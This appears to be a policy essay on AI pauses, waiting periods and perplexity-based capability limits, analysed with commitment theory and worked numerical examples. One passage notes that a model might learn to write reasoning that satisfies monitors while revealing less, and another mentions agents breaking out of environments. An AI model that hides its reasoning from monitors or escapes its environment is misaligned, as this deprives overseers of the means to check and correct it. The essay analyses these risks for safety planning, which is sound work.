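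A developer divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and safety research. The monthly risk is

(risk from operating the current model + risk per advance × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, about 0.69, to S halves the risk.

In this model, a speed limit makes a catastrophe more likely if developers learn nothing about safety while going slower. A developer that advances at half the speed spends twice as long at each level of capability, which doubles the total risk from operating its models. The risk from the advances themselves stays the same.

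Gan's scenario covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows a 12-month delay, and the combined ceiling for three companies is about 4.9% a month.

Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry 57 times the risk that the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of 17.2 months. The developer has 18 + 12 = 30 months. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or about 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, the developer cannot keep both promises under any rule.

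Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. A regulator who can't rule out very low productivity can therefore guarantee the risk ceiling or the deadline, but not both. She can keep to the ceiling by waiting until the research is done, provided that it achieves something, or meet the deadline by accepting whatever risk remains.

This differs from time inconsistency because she may still want to keep both promises but be unable to. If she learns late that the research is unproductive and a rival is close, she will be tempted to abandon the ceiling. Her promises would be more believable if she said in advance which one she will drop if she can't keep both.

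### Learning first

Gan also describes a policy that comes close to the minimum. For a year, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and builds nothing stronger. It then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the research needed for that path takes one eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety.

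Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed with the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including all of the value from the first two years.

These results depend on assumed inputs. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgements and writes that his numbers are not estimates. The productivity figure also comes from the group's guess that a system of risk caps would lower the chance of catastrophe to 40%. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is only 5% to 10%, though over a different period. A lower risk wouldn't change the minimum productivity if the ceiling fell in proportion, but it would make customers' losses harder to justify.

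Gan assumes that the developer obeys the rule, but a later manager would have strong reasons not to. During the year of learning, the existing model carries a risk of about 0.2% a month or less. At full speed, three quarters of the danger would come in the last three of the 18 months. So in month six, the manager sees almost no danger and no income, because customers get nothing until month 30. A company with yearly sales of $60 billion would forgo $150 billion by then.

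Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would make the policy easier to keep. If the regulator could be sure that this research was as productive as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss would need only 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1% of five years' value. A developer that wants a later manager to carry out such a plan therefore has a reason to measure, before the plan begins, how productive its safety research is.

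### Amodei's waiting period

Gan's paper also includes a rule that developers may do capability research only with models that are some months old. Amodei proposed a rule of this kind on November 30, 2026, as the "speed limits" in his principles for a federal law. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that in September Amodei had suggested global talks on a speed limit for AI that improves itself.

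*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) includes the full passage. Amodei describes a range from mundane uses, such as AI that writes code for filtering data, to AI that builds its own successors without human involvement or understanding. He wants to stop companies before they reach the far end. A developer that has a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

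A developer should find these waits easier to keep than a single long pause. At a single stopping point, it saves 4 by continuing and has already received all the trust its promise will earn. If the same totals are spread evenly over ten models, each with its own wait, keeping a wait is worth 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3. Skipping the first wait saves 0.4, but if nobody trusts the developer afterwards, it loses 0.3 on each of the nine remaining models, or 2.7. This incentive holds only while nobody knows which model will be the last. Otherwise, the developer would have no future trust to lose by skipping the last wait, so nobody would trust it to keep that one, and the same reasoning would then apply to each earlier wait.

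A wait also ends on a known date, so nobody has to decide under commercial pressure whether the safeguards are good enough. But it ends on that date even if they aren't, and Amodei's other principles would have to cover that case.

The temptation grows as AI speeds up research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A 90-day wait that withholds this help loses more progress as the help becomes more valuable. To lengthen the wait at that point, the agency would have to make the same kind of unwelcome decision that a planned pause requires.

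Short waits also delay AI development only a little. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He calls his assumptions generous because they apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027, and he is very uncertain about the estimates. In Gan's scenario, delaying development by a year takes a 21-month lag. Lifland would make the wait longer because he thinks getting the risk very low will take many years.

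Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times reports it may lengthen. Lifland expects that, if the company kept this up, it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. He expects a delay of only two or three days from Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop the wait without breaking a promise.

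A developer could get around the rule in several ways. It could improve its models in steps that are each too small to count as significant and trigger a wait. It could describe capability work as safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research. Or it could train a smaller model on the new one's answers and use the smaller model immediately, unless the rule covered such copies. An inspector would need something like an embedded evaluator's access to check which model each research team uses and for what purpose.

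### OpenAI's evolving limit

On the same day, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could change as human capabilities and confidence in safety methods grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman give no number for any limit and don't say who would enforce one.

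OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so a lower score is better. He argues that most of what models can do comes from better prediction.

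Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, on a logarithmic scale. At about 0.76, models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.76 gave it about 47%.

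Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI behaviour better. That milestone could be a replacement for the tools that now read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that the proposal doesn't settle what the milestone is or who would verify it.

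A developer that reached one of these limits would have to stop, and would face the usual temptation to carry on. The temptation would be smaller if rivals also had to stop at the same score, for example under an agreement. Because scores fall gradually from one model to the next, a developer could also see the limit approaching and start on the safeguards early.

But a limit that evolves can also stop constraining developers without anybody breaking it. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman says that OpenAI's limits "can increase over time". Koh and Sanguanmoo's caps rise too, but the regulator who raises them gains nothing from the firm's profits. OpenAI's limits would rise with "confidence" in safety methods, and the people who know most about those methods work for the developers. If a limit is set relative to human capabilities, and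 these include what people can do with AI assistants, each better assistant would also justify a higher limit for the next model.

### Gaming perplexity

Perplexity is a number, which makes it harder to dispute than a written case that a model is safe. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept this but still consider it gameable. They note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so have a misleadingly high perplexity. They judged a simple version of the limit, in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least a few months, to be good but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

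Developers can also change their scores by splitting text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 25% and the word is one token, its score is 1.39. If the word is two tokens, each with a probability of 50%, the average score is 0.69, although the model predicts the word equally well. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. A developer near the limit could appear further from it by switching to longer tokens. Testers could prevent this by scoring whole passages, but they would also need to use the same text for every model. OpenAI's figures come from a private sample of its own code, and other companies haven't published theirs.

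A developer can also make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. In Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that the score doesn't reflect step-by-step reasoning, which has made models drastically more capable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 got similar scores although almost three years separate them. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 could have let GPT-5.2 through. Companies that had to stop at a perplexity limit would probably put more effort into reasoning, which could keep making their models more capable.

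It is also hard to know where to set the limit. Pachocki expects the score to approach an unknown floor, with smaller improvements bringing larger leaps in ability as it gets closer. The same difference in score could therefore mean very different increases in danger at different points on the scale. OpenAI's "other evaluations" would have to make up for this, but such tests have often given developers ambiguous results.

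OpenAI wants the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, how well people can follow what a model is doing. A developer waiting at the limit would then benefit from any training that made its model look easier to follow. Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, so a model might learn to write reasoning that satisfies the monitors while giving them less information about what it will do.

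## Planning on the expectation that nobody will pause

Governments and companies may never adopt rules like these. People who work on AI safety still have to choose what to do this year, and some of their work will be useful only if a pause happens. For example, a team building tools to inspect data centres under a treaty will have wasted most of its effort if nobody signs one. Such a team has to decide whether to plan for a pause that it wants but doesn't expect.

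### Three kinds of planner

The economist Robert Strotz studied a similar choice two decades before Kydland and Prescott. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who chooses the best plan for spending his money will keep to it if his wishes and his means turn out exactly as he expected. He will if he discounts the future at a steady rate. Otherwise he generally won't, and he might respond in one of three ways:

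- He may not notice the problem. He drops his plan for a new one that looks better, and later drops that one too. Strotz called him a spendthrift, and economists now call him naive.
- He may precommit, by ruling out some of his future choices or arranging a penalty for them. Strotz began the paper with Odysseus, who told his crew to add more ropes if he begged for release.
- He may accept that he will disobey some plans, reject those, and choose the best plan that he will actually follow. Strotz called this consistent planning.

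The impatient managers from the earlier example, who count anything that happens later at 0.6 of its value, show the difference. They planned a pause with a loss of 10 and a later gain of 14. Suppose they could instead plan a shorter pause, with a loss of 4 and a later gain of 7. Each pause needs its own preparations, which mean a loss of 1 today. In advance, the long pause is worth 0.6 × 14 − 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 1.4 and the short one is worth 0.6 × 7 − 0.6 × 4 − 1 = 0.8. When the time comes, the managers will call off the long pause, which is then worth 0.6 × 14 − 10 = −1.6, but they would go through with the short one, which is then worth 0.6 × 7 − 4 = 0.2.

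| Managers | Prepare for | What they do later | Value in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The long pause, expecting 1.4 | Call it off | −1 |
| Precommitted, with a device that costs 0.3 today | The long pause | Carry it out | 1.1 |
| Consistent | The short pause | Carry it out | 0.8 |

The naive managers make the most ambitious plan and get the worst result. Managers who correctly predict their own later choices would give up as much as 0.6 for a device that held them to the long pause. Without one, they would settle for the short pause. Strotz thought people would always choose to bind themselves if the future were certain. He believed they rarely do because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open.

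Anthropic's 2026 policy resembles consistent planning. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company would pause for long just because its own policy required it, so he wanted Anthropic to set goals it would actually pursue. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying for the world record.

But a consistent planner can misjudge what she will do later. If the managers would have gone through with the long pause, they lost 0.6 by preparing for the short one. They may also have a motive to underestimate themselves, because if they expect to fail, they have an excuse not to try.

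### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether people may use their own expected failings as an excuse. In the standard case, a student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and writes nothing, the student will get no job. She is able to write the review, but if she agrees, she won't do it.

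The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) sets out the two main answers. Actualists think she should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she can do.

Both answers have awkward consequences. If Procrastinate follows the possibilists' advice and agrees, the student ends up with nothing. If she follows the actualists' advice, she escapes a duty by being unreliable. The problem for actualists is worse in another case from the same article, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to conclude that he should kill one person today, although he could easily kill nobody.

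In *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986), Jackson and Pargetter defended actualism. They held that Procrastinate ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write the review. These claims seem contradictory because she can't do both. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that she ought to say no only because she wouldn't write the review. If she said yes and wrote it, that reason would disappear, and she would have done everything she ought to do.

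Another post on the same blog, *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), agrees with them that possibilists misjudge the decision in front of her. But it argues that a related dispute, over which options to compare, is only about words. Everyone accepts that saying yes and writing the review is best, and that saying no is better than saying yes and writing nothing.

In practice, it matters more what Procrastinate can do today to make herself write the review later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers take a middle position in which her future failure affects her present duty only if she lacks a certain kind of control over it now. If she could make herself write the review by promising the student's supervisor a draft on Friday, she can't cite her laziness as a reason to decline. Likewise, a company that could stake money on a pause, or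 give the decision to an outsider, can't treat its own future reluctance as fixed.

Taking one's failings into account can even be more demanding than ignoring them. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious. Possibilists have to let him play video games tonight, because he could still give the money tomorrow, but actualists require him to read, because otherwise he won't give. An AI company that expects to be tempted not to pause has a similar reason to do dull work now, such as setting up outside monitoring, that would make it more likely to pause later.

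### When somebody else will decide

Actualists and possibilists largely agree about what to do when the person who will fail is someone else. If a colleague knows that Procrastinate won't write the review, both sides can accept that he should advise her to decline, since he can't write it for her and that advice is the best he can do. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, adults shouldn't tell him to.

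An outside researcher who expects no company to pause is in the colleague's position. She can plan around that forecast without excusing anyone, because the decision isn't hers. A chief executive who forecasts the same about his own company is in Procrastinate's position, because he could help make the forecast false. When Amodei calls a pause infeasible, he is mostly predicting what rivals and governments will do, but he is also predicting a decision he would help make.

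The colleague's advice has a drawback if he gives it in public. Possibilists think he is telling Procrastinate something false, since she ought to agree and write the review. If safety researchers tell companies to plan for a world without a pause, officials may conclude that a pause is unnecessary. The researchers can avoid this by saying that the companies should pause and that, if they won't, they should at least take certain precautions. Anthropic's current policy has this form.

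Strotz thought a person over time is like a series of different people. He imagined brothers who share the income from an estate. The oldest decides each year how to divide it, and everyone knows he will die next. He can put the estate into a trust that nobody can revoke, or give extra to his favourites now because the next brother won't favour them. A government that wants a pause but expects its successor not to want one has the same two choices. It can pass a law that is hard to repeal, or spend heavily now on safety work that the successor can't undo.

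### Three strategies

People who doubt that a pause will come have roughly three options. They can do safety work that is useful without a pause, prepare in case one happens, or press for one now because they don't trust promises to pause later.

Karnofsky is the best-known advocate of work that doesn't depend on a pause. He wants to reduce risk as much as possible with the least harm to the business. He thinks that when companies demand huge sacrifices for small gains in safety, they take time away from their most careful employees, encourage staff to follow the letter of the rules, and turn people against safety work. He also thinks lawmakers are currently much more likely to require what companies already do than what nobody does. If companies adopt more precautions that don't slow them down, governments can gradually make those precautions compulsory.

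This strategy relies on the belief that modest safety improvements make a real difference. If developers need far better safety measures than anyone is on track to have, adding easy ones might not change the outcome. Karnofsky doesn't think developers are in that position. He can imagine a situation in which Anthropic's best option would be to pause alone to warn others, but he doesn't want to promise this in advance.

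Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, instead sorts plans by how much political will there is. With a great deal, governments could agree to slow down for years and spend heavily on safety. With somewhat less, the US government might protect its companies' lead so that they could use part of it to reduce risk. With less again, a single leading company might use a lead of a few months for the same purpose. At the low end, a company is mostly unconcerned, and a small group of worried employees does what it can with few resources.

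Sorting plans by how much political will they assume helps show what each piece of work is for. A method for catching a misbehaving model that needs few resources is useful to a small group of employees, while a system for inspecting foreign data centres is useful only if governments cooperate. Sorting also keeps people from choosing one forecast and ignoring the rest. But political will depends partly on what the people making these plans do. Critics of Karnofsky made this point about Anthropic, arguing that a company that regrets the lack of will for a pause should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable.

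Fist, Khan and colleagues argued for preparation when they asked governments to start on verification without being sure that slowing down was a good idea. In *AI pause the case for ASAP*, Katja Grace argues for pressing for a pause immediately. She says nobody can stop AI development at the precise moment it becomes necessary, because stopping takes time and the danger keeps growing meanwhile. She also thinks people's sense that a pause is impossible is a major obstacle to support for one.

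### How the forecast can make itself true

If people prepare for a pause only when they expect one, their doubts can help to prevent it. Suppose a team can choose between preparing for a pause and doing other safety work. Preparation yields 10 if a pause comes and 1 if it doesn't, and the other work yields 4 either way. If the chance of a pause is 20%, preparation is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8,

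which is less than 4, so the team does the other work. But suppose the preparation itself makes a pause more likely, because governments will more readily agree to something they know how to check. If it raises the chance to 40%, it is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6,

and the team should have prepared. Its forecast of 20% was correct, but only because it acted on it.

Preparation is the better choice only if it makes a pause much more likely. The two choices are equally good when the chance of a pause is one in three, so preparation has to raise the chance by more than 13 percentage points. If it raises the chance only to 25%, preparation is worth 3.25, and the sceptical team is right.

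A single team will rarely have so much influence. Suppose a hundred teams face this choice, and each one that prepares raises the chance by 0.2 points. A team that prepares gets about 2.8 if none of the others do, and 4.6 if all of them do. A team that looks only at the return on its own work should prepare if it expects at least 66 others to do so. It is stable for every team to do the other work, and also for every team to prepare. Each team gets 0.6 more if they all prepare, but no team can bring that about alone. A funder who supports most of the teams could, and so could enough teams publicly committing to start together.

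A reader who replied to Grace doubted that the belief that a pause is impossible matters so much. He thought the main obstacle was that few people expect AI to become dangerous soon, and that this was changing rapidly. If so, preparation would do less to raise the chance of a pause, but that chance would also rise without it. He agreed that having the means to pause would help even if nobody used them immediately, because governments could then stop faster later. He urgently wanted good verification plans, although he expected the best time for a pause to be more than a year away.

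Expecting a pause can also do harm. A company that thinks one is coming may borrow money and train as many powerful models as it can beforehand. Safety teams that are too confident of a pause will neglect work that would help without one, and if no pause comes, their payoff will be 1 instead of 4.

### Pause now or pause later

Supporters of a later pause hope that more capable AI will help with safety research during it. One of them thinks an international pause might plausibly be ten times as beneficial if it came when AI could substantially speed up that research. He thinks pausing shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

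*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* gives several reasons the later pause may never happen. Human-level AI would be extremely valuable, so companies would lobby hard against stopping. An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up work on stronger AI, probably by more, because progress in capability is easier to measure than progress in safety. Small groups could then do dangerous research that inspectors would struggle to find. Developers would have to weigh a certain loss from pausing against an uncertain catastrophe, and the author doesn't expect them to weigh these rationally.

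The author admits that one trend could help. If AI takes people's jobs, the public may dislike it enough to outweigh the commercial pressure.

A commenter in *Will someone write about the symbolic importance of the ask* adds that a pause triggered by later evaluations requires that people still care when models become dangerous, that the plan is still relevant, and that the evaluations work. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is about 34%.

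If a later pause is worth ten times as much as a pause now, a 34% chance of getting it is still the better choice. That chance is worth 3.4, while even a certain pause now is worth 1. Pausing now would come out ahead only if the three chances each fell below about 46%. A pause now isn't certain either, since no major government has asked for one.

But this comparison assumes that there can be only one pause. Suppose a pause now is worth 1 in itself, a pause in two years would be worth 10, and pausing now changes the chance of the later one by d. Pausing now is then worth

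1 + 10d.

A pause now is worth 3 if it makes the later pause 20 percentage points more likely, and −1 if it makes the later pause 20 points less likely. Both sides can accept that the later pause matters more and still disagree about whether to pause now, because they disagree about d, the change in the later pause's probability.

Grace thinks d is positive because a first pause would build the machinery for another and show the public that institutions can control a technology. Others worry that governments have limited willingness to pause and would use it up too early, or that the public would turn against the idea if a costly pause achieved nothing visible. A reader commenting on *AI pause the case for ASAP* compared a pause to the Covid pandemic, which taught scientists a lot but, in his view, damaged the public's attitude to measures against the next one. He was much less sure whether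 the same would be true of AI.

A first pause might also be hard to end. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear power for a planned three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. By contrast, scientists who halted research on recombinant DNA in 1974 resumed it fairly soon. An AI pause that ends only when developers can prove their models safe could last much longer than its planners wanted, because nobody knows how to prove this.

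Strotz's work suggests a compromise between pausing now and merely intending to pause later. He noticed that people like to schedule hardship for later. The US Army used this by giving volunteers leave from the day they enlisted, so they committed at once but started serving later. A government might likewise accept a pause that begins in a year more readily than one that begins tomorrow. But if it only announces the pause, it will probably postpone it when the date arrives, as Akerlof did with his box, so it would have to bind itself on the day it agrees.

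Strotz also trusted people to make sensible decisions about their own lives a couple of years in advance, when no immediate pleasure would distract them. This is an argument for deciding now whether to pause in two years. The argument is weaker for AI than for household savings, because a government would be guessing how dangerous models will be by then. A fixed date at least avoids disputes about whether a model has reached a threshold, although companies could rush to finish training runs before it.

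More than 110 people planned to march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on July 11 to ask the companies' leaders for a public promise to pause frontier development if the others did too. Such a promise takes less courage than pausing alone, but each company would still have to believe the others.

### Is the premise true?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work in 2026, so the premise that nobody will pause is literally false. Karnofsky's claim was only about long pauses required by a company's own policy. The 2026 pauses don't refute it, because most were short and only one followed a preset threshold.

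A planner needs separate forecasts for different kinds of pause, because a single probability such as 20% can't show how much they differ. Short pauses by single companies are now fairly common, at least after a serious incident. No company has paused for many months while its rivals continued, and no two governments have agreed to pause together.

Preparation for short pauses is probably underrated. OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety work priority during their pauses. A company could keep a list of experiments ready for a pause, so that staff and computing power didn't sit idle while managers decided what to do. If the chance of a short pause is 80%, preparing for it beats the other work as long as it yields more than 4.75 when the pause comes, so it doesn't need to yield 10.

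The case for preparing for an international pause is weaker, though the employees' statement and the talks between the United States and China have made it stronger than it was in 2023. Neither government has promised to slow down, so these events are better evidence that preparation could be useful than that a pause is likely.

The events of 2026 also give some support to both sides of the argument about timing. OpenAI paused again in September, which fits Grace's idea that a first pause makes another easier, but it might have done so anyway after a new incident. Companies were more willing to stop than in 2023, although they had much more money at stake. For short pauses, this counts against the idea that growing commercial pressure makes every later pause harder. A reader of *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* asked how going public would affect a company's willingness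 to pause. Anthropic's pause doesn't settle this, because the company had not yet had to explain many disappointing quarters to its new shareholders.

### When a mixture makes sense

Uncertainty about whether a pause will come doesn't by itself justify dividing effort between strategies. In the example, if half the effort goes into preparation and this raises the chance of a pause to 30%, the total is worth 0.5 × 3.7 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.85. That is less than putting all the effort into other work (4) or all of it into preparation (4.6). Splitting the effort gives up half of the other work without making a pause likely enough to compensate.

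The result changes if the first efforts in each field achieve the most. This is plausible because a few engineers can build a first inspection tool, and the hundredth will add less to it. Suppose the first half of the possible effort in either field produces 70% of that field's total yield.

| Effort on preparation | Chance of a pause | Value with constant returns | Value if the first half yields 70% |
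|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Half | 30% | 3.85 | 5.39 |
| All | 40% | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With diminishing returns, the mixture is best even if preparation has no effect on the chance of a pause. It would be worth 4.76 in that case, so a funder who doubts the self-fulfilling argument can also accept it. The mixture matters mainly for the field as a whole, so an engineer who knows how to secure chips can spend all her time on verification while a colleague works on methods for monitoring models.

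Work that helps with or without a pause should come first. Better security makes a model harder to steal during a race, and during a pause it keeps a rival from stealing the model and continuing to develop it. The kind of monitoring OpenAI uses to catch agents breaking out of their environments could also help inspectors check that a company has stopped training. Such work can be worth more than a specialised project that looks better under one forecast. In the example, work worth 5 with or without a pause beats both the preparation and the other work, even at a 40% chance of a pause.

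Pressing for an immediate pause is harder to combine with the other two strategies, because it can affect them. It might make modest regulation look moderate and easier to pass, or it might convince officials that everyone worried about AI wants to stop it completely. People inside companies may lose influence if their employers associate them with the campaign. These effects are a reason for different organisations to pursue different strategies and to say openly which one they have chosen.

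A funder also has to decide when to change the mixture. She could plan now to move money into verification if the United States and China begin trial inspections, and to move some of it back if their talks end without any. By then the teams she supports will have hired staff for their current projects and will have good arguments for continuing, so her plan, like a conditional pause plan, may be hard to keep. She can make it easier to keep by funding some of the teams for one year at a time.
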